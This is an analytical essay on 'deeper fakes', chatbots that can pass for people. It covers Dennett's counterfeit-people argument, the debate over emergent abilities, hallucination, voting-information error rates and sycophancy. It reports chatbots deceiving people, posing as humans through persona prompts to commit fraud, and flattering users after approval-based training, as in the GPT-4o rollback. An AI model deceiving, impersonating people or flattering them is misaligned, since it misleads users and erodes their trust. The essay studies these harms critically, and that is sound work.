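# "Deeper Fakes": Capable Chatbots, Impersonation and the Evidence of Harm

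## What the "deeper fakes" concern claims

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording that artificial intelligence has made or altered, usually so that a real person appears to do or say something that never happened. A deeper fake is an artificial conversation partner convincing enough to pass for a person. It can work through text messages alone, provided it can answer questions, refer back to last week's exchange and change its tone when the other person grows suspicious. Chatbots can now do this, and the worry is that fraud will become cheaper, people will become attached to software, and the public will stop trusting strangers online.

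The phrase has no settled definition and no known inventor. The closest thing to a coinage in print is the heading "Deeperfakes" in Fast Company Middle East's *GPT-powered deepfakes are a ‘powder keg’*, an early 2023 article about startups whose video avatars recite scripts written by a language model. The article does not define the word. Researchers had by then described much the same thing under other names. Horvitz (2022), in *On the Horizon*, wrote of "interactive deepfakes", which impersonate people in live exchanges. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Mimetic Models*, wrote of models that simulate a specific individual in new situations. Both terms centre on copies of real people, but a deeper fake can also be an invented person, such as a widow on a dating site or a bank clerk.

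### How a text predictor becomes a conversation partner

Nearly every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained to predict text. In training, the model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (Strasser, 2023) gives a figure of 499 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020. In the field, "scale" means the size of a model together with the data and computation used to train it.

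The program writes by picking one of the probable tokens, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different, even contradictory, answers.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang explains how a language model can hold a conversation, using an example that appears in Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. A model given the opening line of a dialogue between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write both parts. If the speakers are instead a helpful AI assistant and someone who wants its help, a real person can supply the second speaker's words while the model continues to write the assistant's. Chiang considers the chatbot a character, as fictional as the Caesar in that dialogue. His account is useful even to readers who don't share his views on machine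 consciousness, because it explains why the same model can be a patient tutor in one conversation and a lonely engineer in another.

Developers set the model's default character through post-training, further training after the text-prediction stage. They typically train the model on sample conversations, collect ratings of competing answers and then train it to give the kind of answer that rates well. People often rate agreement highly, so one side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Whoever deploys the model can then add a persona prompt, a set of instructions to speak as a particular human character with an age, a job, a home town and careless punctuation. The chatbot is the finished program through which people converse with the model. Its memory is largely stored text that the program gives the model. At each turn the program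 supplies the conversation so far, and some products also save notes about the user and insert them in later sessions.

### What answering back changes

McIlroy-Young and colleagues write that deepfakes tend to present "a static, precomputed set of behaviors". Because a clip is fixed, journalists can examine the file, find out where the person really was that day and publish a correction for everyone who saw it. A conversation with a chatbot impersonating someone usually has an audience of one, and when that person raises a doubt, the chatbot answers it. But the person can also test the chatbot by asking something unexpected or proposing to meet, which isn't possible with a video.

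The two kinds of fake are now converging. Horvitz sketched video calls in which software handles the nods, greetings and goodbyes, and a human operator takes over when the conversation gets complicated. In January 2026 the computer scientist Siwei Lyu forecast that scammers would move from fixed videos to avatars that respond in real time (Lyu, 2026, *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*). The meaning of "deepfake" has also broadened. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, a 2025 review that tabulates more than 170 published uses of the term, includes not only face swaps but also some synthetic heart traces that researchers made to protect patients' privacy.

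For some purposes, an artificial conversation partner hardly has to be good at all. Cardiff University's *Philosophical foundations for chatbot regulation* describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist by rephrasing the user's statements as questions. "I am unhappy" might come back as "How long have you been unhappy?" The program matched patterns and had no model of unhappiness or anything else. Users still credited it with human qualities, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect, and designers learned that they could exploit this tendency to win trust. By 1972 ELIZA had conversed with another early chatbot, PARRY, over the forerunner of the internet, an exchange that American Scientist's *The Manipulative Side of Chatbots and AI* (2025) calls historic, if a little stilted.

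Many of ELIZA's users knew they were typing to a computer, so attributing a mind to a program is different from mistaking it for a human. Either could lead to harm. People who grow fond of a companion chatbot, one used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, usually know that it is a program, but people defrauded by a chatbot usually do not.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, gave the concern its best-known form in an essay for *The Atlantic* in May 2023. Strasser and two colleagues had earlier trained GPT-3 further on his works, with his permission, and experts on his philosophy could pick his real answer out of a set of five only about half the time. In a 2022 interview, Dennett used the word "counterfeiting" for machine output that passes as the view of a real person. In the essay, he extended the idea to any AI system that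 passes as a real human in digital settings. He called such systems counterfeit people and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", in a passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces.

Dennett argues by analogy with money. People accept money from strangers because they trust it, and undetectable counterfeits would destroy that trust, so states have punished forgers severely, in many cases with death. Conversation also depends on trust, and AI now lets anyone fake the person on the other end. Dennett thought people have little defence because they can hardly help taking the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. He saw two dangers. Companies and governments that control the fakes could use them to steer what people believe, which would deprive democracy of the informed consent he believed it depends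 on. Or people would protect themselves by turning off their attention altogether. Even reliable methods of exposing the fakes would leave enormous damage to trust, presumably because everyone would have to keep applying them.

Dennett therefore wanted the law to forbid making counterfeit people or passing them along. He proposed watermarks, strict liability for makers (liability without proof of negligence or bad intent) and, according to Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History*, life in prison. The same article complains that he never made clear whether ChatGPT itself would be an offense, or only passing it off as a real person.

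Readers of Dennett's philosophy objected that if it is useful to treat a chatbot as having beliefs, then by his own standard it has them, and they asked what is counterfeit about it. One commenter at Daily Nous answered that Dennett had never equated "person" with "intentional system". A chatbot could have beliefs in his sense without being a person, and the case for banning chatbots from posing as people requires only that they are not people. This reply seems right and clears Dennett of inconsistency, but it does not show that the harms he predicted will occur.

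Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, made a more damaging objection by challenging the history. On his account, forgery mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control over the currency to pay salaries and levy taxes. In many periods, false money helped trade where gold and silver coins were scarce. The death penalty for forgery was abolished as power passed to parliaments in the nineteenth century, which is odd if forgery had threatened society itself. In the comments, Tim Worstall separated two crimes that Dennett had treated as one. Base-metal coins destroy confidence in coins, whereas a coin of proper gold made outside the royal mint costs the king his fee but leaves the person who accepts it no worse off.

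Worstall's distinction applies well to chatbots. One that poses as a grandson in trouble is like a coin of base metal, while one that discloses that it is a chatbot and gives sound advice is closer to a good gold coin from the wrong mint. Somebody may lose income or standing to the second kind, which may explain some of the alarm among people who write and talk for a living, but the user gets what they bargained for. So the analogy supports, at most, a rule that people be told when their conversation partner or a message is artificial. Such a label would make a counterfeit banknote worthless, but a labelled chatbot can still be useful. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, sides with Dennett and asks for roughly such a rule, plus a ban on chatbots using the first person.

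The analogy is also weak on watermarks. Dennett's model was the EURion constellation, a pattern on genuine banknotes that copying machines recognise. His scheme for AI would instead mark the fakes, and a dishonest maker has every reason to leave the mark off. Real people carry no mark, and giving them one would mean more identity checks. Schliesser points out that societies already live with passwords, two-factor verification and passport controls, and he fears that an overreaction would create a surveillance society, which would also damage trust.

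A different objection is that the harms are real but have little to do with human-like AI. Another commenter on Schliesser's post, Alex SL, asked what AI adds beyond making fraud slightly more efficient, given that human fraudsters already work the dating apps and human broadcasters already lie about politics. Schliesser observes that critics diagnosed the control of attention a century ago. The objection has force against Dennett's "for the first time in history", but less against a claim that AI increases the amount of harm. In romance-baiting, a fraudster builds an emotional bond over weeks of messages and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The wages for writing those messages limit how many victims one gang can pursue, so software that removes the wages could increase the amount of fraud without creating a new kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for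 the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* frames the issue as "New Capabilities for Bad Actors, or Just Cost Reduction?", but the word "just" may understate the effect of lower costs.

The part of Dennett's argument that survives describes how undetectable fakes could wear down trust. Whether they do is an empirical question, but a difficult one to study. *Unsettled Law* (2024) observes that the damage might slowly impede society "even if there is no single, concrete harm". In that case, there would be no plaintiff to bring a claim to court, and researchers would have nothing obvious to count.

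### Three claims and the evidence for them

The concern joins three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that growing capability brings properties nobody planned. The University of Sydney's *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* states it plainly: "None of us was expecting the arrival of super communicators." The technical term is "emergent ability". In the narrow sense, this is an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. In the broad sense, it is any ability that nobody designed into the model. In an early example, Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) found deception strategies in GPT-4-era models and none in earlier ones. The ability may have been new, but *From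 Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that Hagendorff's prompts supplied the goal that called for deception.

The human-likeness of chatbots may be less accidental than the claim suggests. Marcus holds that generative systems "were built for mimicry", and the consumer group Public Citizen writes of a corporate rush to create counterfeit humans. The same doubt applies to the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and says which is the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that models passed when given persona prompts, which instruct them to seem human.

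The second claim is that human-like conversation makes impersonation and fraud cheaper, and that it also makes them more effective. The first part could be true without the second, because a chatbot that is a worse con artist than a human could still make money if it costs almost nothing to run. Anecdotes seldom settle either part. Marcus repeats a story about a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a fake video of the politician Mark Carney, but the story is third-hand and concerns an ordinary deepfake.

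The third claim is that convincing artificial partners harm individuals, through dependence or bad advice, and harm public trust. The individual harms can occur even when people are told that the partner is artificial. The loss of trust could spread even to people who have never met a fake, if they hear enough about fakes.

No single kind of evidence can test all of these claims. Theory and benchmark scores can help show whether abilities really appear without warning, but they do not measure harm to victims. Tests of a model on its own show what it will do under given instructions, not how often people give those instructions. Experiments on people can isolate a cause because the researcher decides at random who talks to a machine, but most are short, and the volunteers do not risk their savings. Interviews with fraudsters and their victims explain how an operation works from the inside.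 They do not yield rates, however, and the speakers may have reasons to shade the story. Crime records count real losses but miss whatever victims do not report, and a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. Randomised trials of companion chatbots can separate the effect of the chatbot from the loneliness that drew people to it, at least over the weeks a trial lasts. Surveys measure how far people trust what they meet online, but they must be repeated over years, or paired with an experiment, before anyone can attribute a change to chatbots.

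## Theory and benchmarks: do new abilities appear without warning?

The claim that models develop unplanned properties as they become more capable is easy to defend if "emergent" is used in its broad sense. Programmers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but they don't write in the rule that the verb "bring" needs an object. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed" and treats such emergence as normal in deep learning. That is true, but it settles very little, because harmless abilities such as spelling are also undesigned.

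The narrow sense is the worrying one because developers, banks and police would have no trend to watch if one generation of models lacked an ability and the next had it in full. They could prepare if models gradually became convincing companions. Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, mostly over arithmetic and exam questions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute as unresolved.

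### The jumps that started the argument

The most widely used definition of the narrow sense comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). On a graph of test scores against scale, the line for an emergent ability stays flat at the level of guessing and then climbs steeply. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of Wei's paper.

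The standard example of a sudden new ability is three-digit addition. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) repeat these figures in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Wei and colleagues put the point of emergence at 13 billion, where the score was still low. Choosing that point requires a judgment about how much improvement counts as emergence.

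A better example of failed anticipation is Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and none of the suggested design changes, so those changes had not been necessary.

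Wei and colleagues recognised that the thresholds could vary. They pointed to 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two models more than twice its size scored close to chance, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They also warned that a test which accepts only perfect answers might make gradual improvement look like a jump.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

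Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that warning into a theory. They start from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero for a perfect prediction and large for a confident mistake. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. In their illustration it follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, so halving the loss always requires multiplying the model's size by the same factor. The chance p of getting a token right, which is e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too.

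If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all ten are right (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
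| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

At p = 0.5 the model gets half of the tokens right but answers only about one question in a thousand correctly, so it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions. As p increases from 0.8 to 0.95, which takes about two halvings of the loss, the score rises from 11% to 60%. Counting wrong tokens instead would show steady progress throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens in a real answer are not independent, but they found that the approximation reproduced the shape of the published jumps.

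Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden. A model earns a mark only when it ranks the right option first, so it gets no credit as that option rises from last place to second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general pattern: an underlying score that rises smoothly appears to leap when results are reported against a pass mark.

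Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, they saw the familiar jump. When they instead counted the tokens that needed correcting in the same answers, the jump disappeared. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The team then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the jumps Wei had labelled by hand occurred under two scoring rules, perfect match and multiple choice. They added that a few jumps might appear by luck because there were so many combinations of tests, scoring rules and model families.

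Finally, the researchers created apparent jumps on purpose. A simple image network reproduced pictures with steadily less error as it grew. When they counted a picture as reproduced only if the error fell below a cut-off they chose, the network seemed to acquire the skill all at once.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) offers a more natural case. It compared 19 models on a Korean reasoning test and found that scores stayed near zero until training passed about 2 × 10^25 computing operations, then rose sharply. Trends fitted to the weaker models, leaving out the top five, correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do on every step except the last. On one set of problems, that last step was a simple division. The most likely explanation is that small errors had accumulated over the earlier steps, as they do in p^10.

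Averages can also mislead. Wu and Lo, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, sorted exam questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose early, dipped, and rose again. The two trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both turned upward.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes only that some claimed jumps appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out real ones. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives went further, writing that statistical analysis had "debunked" the 2022 paper, which had raised the same possibility about its own results.

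### What the mirage argument leaves standing

Some jumps seem to survive a change of scoring rule. Berti and colleagues list several, including naming elements of the periodic table and translating French into English. The translation example is weak because BLEU, the partial-credit score used, rewards matching runs of words and can itself rise suddenly, as Schaeffer and colleagues show. Berti and colleagues also fairly object to scoring answers by counting wrong tokens. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000, so partial credit for digits may measure something other than skill at addition.

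Whether an ability seems to appear abruptly can depend partly on chance. Two models of identical design can differ in their random seed, the number that sets their starting values and the order of their training data. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of small models on addition, then tested them on numbers longer than those in the training examples. At many sizes the copies fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. A curve through one copy of each size could look abrupt or smooth, depending on the seed. Berti and colleagues report that the proportion of successful copies rose smoothly with size, and that in a companion experiment on exam questions the clusters remained separate under a continuous measure of loss. So a jump can be real for a single training run even though its odds change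 gradually. Frontier models are too expensive for anyone to train hundreds of copies to measure those odds.

Sun and Wang, also in the survey, pooled thousands of published models and found the classic sharp transition on none of their twelve benchmarks. Pooling so many different designs could hide a jump that occurs within a single model family, but the result also suggests that the early evidence relied heavily on a few famous models.

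A more practical reply is that the mathematics is right, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. CSET makes this point. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates it with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher with each week of training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. Many real tasks also involve a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the rest. A fraud victim, for example, loses money only when the whole deception works.

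Researchers also drew the smooth curves only after they had seen the jumps. To use such a curve as a warning, they would have to know beforehand which task to break down and into which parts. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. Barak adds that a developer may predict a model's overall loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

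I think the metric argument therefore wins on the mechanism in many cases and loses on the question of warning.

### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for the threshold in a model's loss rather than its size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them at intervals during training on twelve sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and maths word problems, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. A small model and a large one with the same loss did about equally well.

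A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 11%, which gives no reason in itself to expect a change there. Du and colleagues accordingly redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. The older definition, based on model size, follows from theirs if a model with N parameters has a loss of L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that no increase in size removes and N₀ and α are positive constants. An ability with its threshold at loss η then appears once N exceeds N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

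They also tried scoring rules that give partial credit, including the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps disappeared when they used this score. On a four-option exam, however, a model that knows nothing can get a Brier score of 0.75 by spreading its confidence evenly. Du and colleagues found that scores did improve before the threshold, but only from worse than 0.75 towards 0.75, as the models learned to spread their confidence evenly. The models began to do better than guessing at the same loss as before.

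This is probably the best evidence for an ability with a true starting point. But Du and colleagues saw only a bend at that point, and scores rose gradually afterwards, so anyone who kept testing would have had some time to notice.

The threshold also does not transfer reliably from one model to another. Loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one laboratory cannot be compared directly with 2.2 in another. Equal loss also does not guarantee equal ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who gave two copies of the same model further training, one on Basque alone and one on Basque with some English. The copies became equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the one trained with some English then jumped by eight points on the Basque tests, apparently because the other had lost the ability to learn from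 examples in a prompt.

The reason for a threshold is less clear. In work covered by the survey, Gu and colleagues propose that a model has limited capacity and uses it for whatever reduces the loss most. In their experiments, the model learned almost none of the facts that made up too small a share of the training text, even after thousands of exposures to each one. A slightly larger model, or a slightly larger share, could make those facts worth storing.

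### Whether "emergent" is the right word

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. In the study of complex systems, a property emerges when a system reorganises so that a new, simpler description can predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. This reorganisation can be gradual. A half-written program may suddenly start working when someone adds the last line, but that is not emergence.

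Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two ways complex behaviour can arise. In physics, it comes from interactions among many simple, similar parts, which they call "knowledge-out". Brains, economies and language models instead absorb structure from a complicated environment, which they call "knowledge-in". A test score can't establish emergence in the second kind of system, because the ability may have come from the training data. To show emergence, researchers would have to find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues consider the existing evidence suggestive but incomplete.

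A related doubt is about what the tests measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of these disputes, includes the position of Lu and colleagues, who attributed the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and skill at using examples in a prompt. They found almost nothing emergent when they removed the examples. Their models are now old, and Berti and colleagues question whether the result holds for the much stronger models that followed.

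This critique applies more strongly to conversation than to arithmetic. The human writing in the training data includes forum threads, interviews and fictional dialogue, and post-training adds more conversation, so it would be strange to call a model's conversation emergent in the complex-systems sense merely because it is good. However, Krakauer and colleagues' standard is demanding and was never meant to measure surprise, and an ability that comes directly from the training data can still surprise the model's developers.

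### Attempts to forecast abilities

Attempts to predict what models will be able to do have had mixed results. According to CSET, participants in forecasting competitions run by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt badly underestimated in 2021 how well models would do on certain tests by 2022. Their forecasts the following year were much closer. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had predicted some of the model's performance from runs using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It did not disclose the method, and it conceded that some abilities remained unpredictable.

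To predict when an ability will appear, Snell and colleagues train a small model specifically for a task and see how far this lowers the scale at which the ability appears. Berti and colleagues report that this method can predict an ability in models up to about four times the scale of those tested, which may be less than the step from one generation to the next.

Later work predicts performance better, within limits. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may already assign a high probability to the crucial steps when given the solution. By combining such measurements, they predicted how 18 models would rank on difficult reasoning tests. The average correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.81,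 against 0.36 for ordinary loss. They also projected scores during training across an eighteenfold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods. They cite Lourie and colleagues' finding that only a minority of the usual trend lines for particular tasks extrapolate reliably.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a component inside the network to predict when an ability would suddenly appear. Thirty small language models with identical settings learned, at different points in training, to continue a pattern that had occurred earlier in a text. Each model first formed a component that looks back at the previous token. The timing of this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability, typically about 15% of training in advance. The forecast worked because researchers already knew which component to watch.

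Neither method transfers easily to charm or bluffing. One relies on having a solution to compare against, as a maths problem does, but a friendly conversation can go well in countless ways. For the other, researchers would first have to find the internal component that comes before rapport, if there is one. Forecasts based on scale would also miss the effects of post-training. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), post-training can shift test results substantially with no change in pre-training computation, so that models of similar scale get very different scores.

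### What can be unanticipated about conversation

Of the abilities on Wei's list, following instructions is the closest to conversational skill. At first it seemed to appear suddenly, because training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at about 68 billion. Then other researchers got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and OpenAI used human ratings to train one with 1.3 billion whose answers human raters preferred to those of much larger models. The threshold fell about fiftyfold because developers worked to lower it, so the ability hardly emerged by accident as models grew.

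The ability to pass for a person could still appear abruptly. In a chat of twenty replies, any of which might give the machine away, a chatbot whose replies are each safe 80% of the time would get through undetected about once in ninety attempts. At 95% it would succeed about one time in three, and at 99% about four times in five. This calculation only restates the p^10 example, and real people may be more forgiving, since they overlook odd remarks and accept excuses. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no study showing whether human judgement has thresholds of this sort. If it does, the public would experience steady improvement in the replies as a sudden change.

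Something like that may have happened with ChatGPT, whose release surprised many researchers as well as the public. The University of Sydney's remark that nobody was expecting "super communicators" fairly describes that surprise, but it would be misleading as an explanation of the skill, which developers had aimed for in post-training. They had much less idea how long a given model could keep a stranger fooled, or which release would be the first to do so.

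## Tests of the models alone: deception, flattery and confident falsehood

Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the polls close at nine when they close at eight. The model may have lacked reliable information and produced a plausible time. It may have agreed with a voter who had already mentioned nine. Or someone may have instructed it to keep the voter from voting. The voter misses the election in every case, but error, flattery and deliberate deception need different remedies. Researchers can study all three behaviors without human subjects by giving a model written questions or scenarios and scoring its answers.

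### Why a model guesses

Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with text prediction. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. The training text shows that a question about someone's birthday is answered with a date, but for an obscure person nothing in it favours the right date over the other 364. A model that imitates the text well will spread its probability over many dates, and the one the program picks will nearly always be wrong.

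Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with judging. In their test, the model judges a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. It accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it judges. The exact bound subtracts two terms. One is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. By the resulting rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the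 share of things seen only once.

This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, but it applies to models before post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The two results seem compatible if "I don't know" counts as failing to match the truth.

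Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that always guesses will rank above an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Human raters also discourage admissions of ignorance, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

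The proposed remedy is to announce a penalty for wrong answers in the test's instructions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.9. Some school examinations have used similar penalties. Public leaderboards do give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but they aren't the only cause. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which chooses its own training targets.

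Some hallucinations become less common as models improve. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and found one. Reasoning can't recover facts that were never in the training text, such as a person's birthday, though a web search might.

### Error rates on voting questions

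Voting rules are a hard test even for chatbots that search the web, because the rules differ between states and change between elections. An NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), describes a study of seven chatbots before the November 2026 midterms, commissioned by the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a fact that was wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot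 in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through an API, the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

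De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, had asked six models similar questions in June. They judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete. Another 16% were essentially correct but left out something a voter might need, 6% were out of date and 6% were wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Across all six models, 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete.

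In both studies, OpenAI's chatbot was well ahead of Anthropic's, but both asked each question only once, which was Anthropic's complaint. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed. Their 12% of wrong or outdated answers, like the nonprofit's 13.9%, is therefore a rate for difficult and changeable facts, and chatbots probably do better on ordinary questions. About half of the answers in that 12% had once been true. Repeating last cycle's deadline is a different failure from inventing a birthday, and penalties for guessing might do little to fix it.

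The habit of filling gaps with specific, plausible detail can help someone building a deeper fake. A chatbot posing as a clerk at a particular bank may give itself away with the wrong branch address, but one posing as an invented widow can't get her birthday or home town wrong, because she has no real ones. It only has to keep her story consistent, which stored notes make easier. So factual accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model can play an invented person.

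### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers guide post-training with scores called reward signals, which can measure correctness and safety as well as whether people like an answer. Sycophancy comes from rewarding answers that people like. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI saw the effect in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, after an update to its GPT-4o model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that besides flattering people, the updated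 model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and to how current the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This implies that the model already tended to flatter users. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so it's uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

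None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users, who liked it, but a trial that measures approval can't detect when a model has become too good at winning it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and released it. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over personality problems.

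Nobody at OpenAI planned this behaviour, so it is emergent in the broad sense. But it came from a change in post-training, with no increase in scale, and the company could reverse it within about a day.

Models don't agree with everything, however. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as those about noncitizen voting or rigged machines. All six models usually refuted the claims, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time in English. Muse Spark hedged in 22% of answers and Google's Gemini in 18%, more than the others. Each question was asked on its own, and the researchers note that a longer conversation might move a model towards the user's view.

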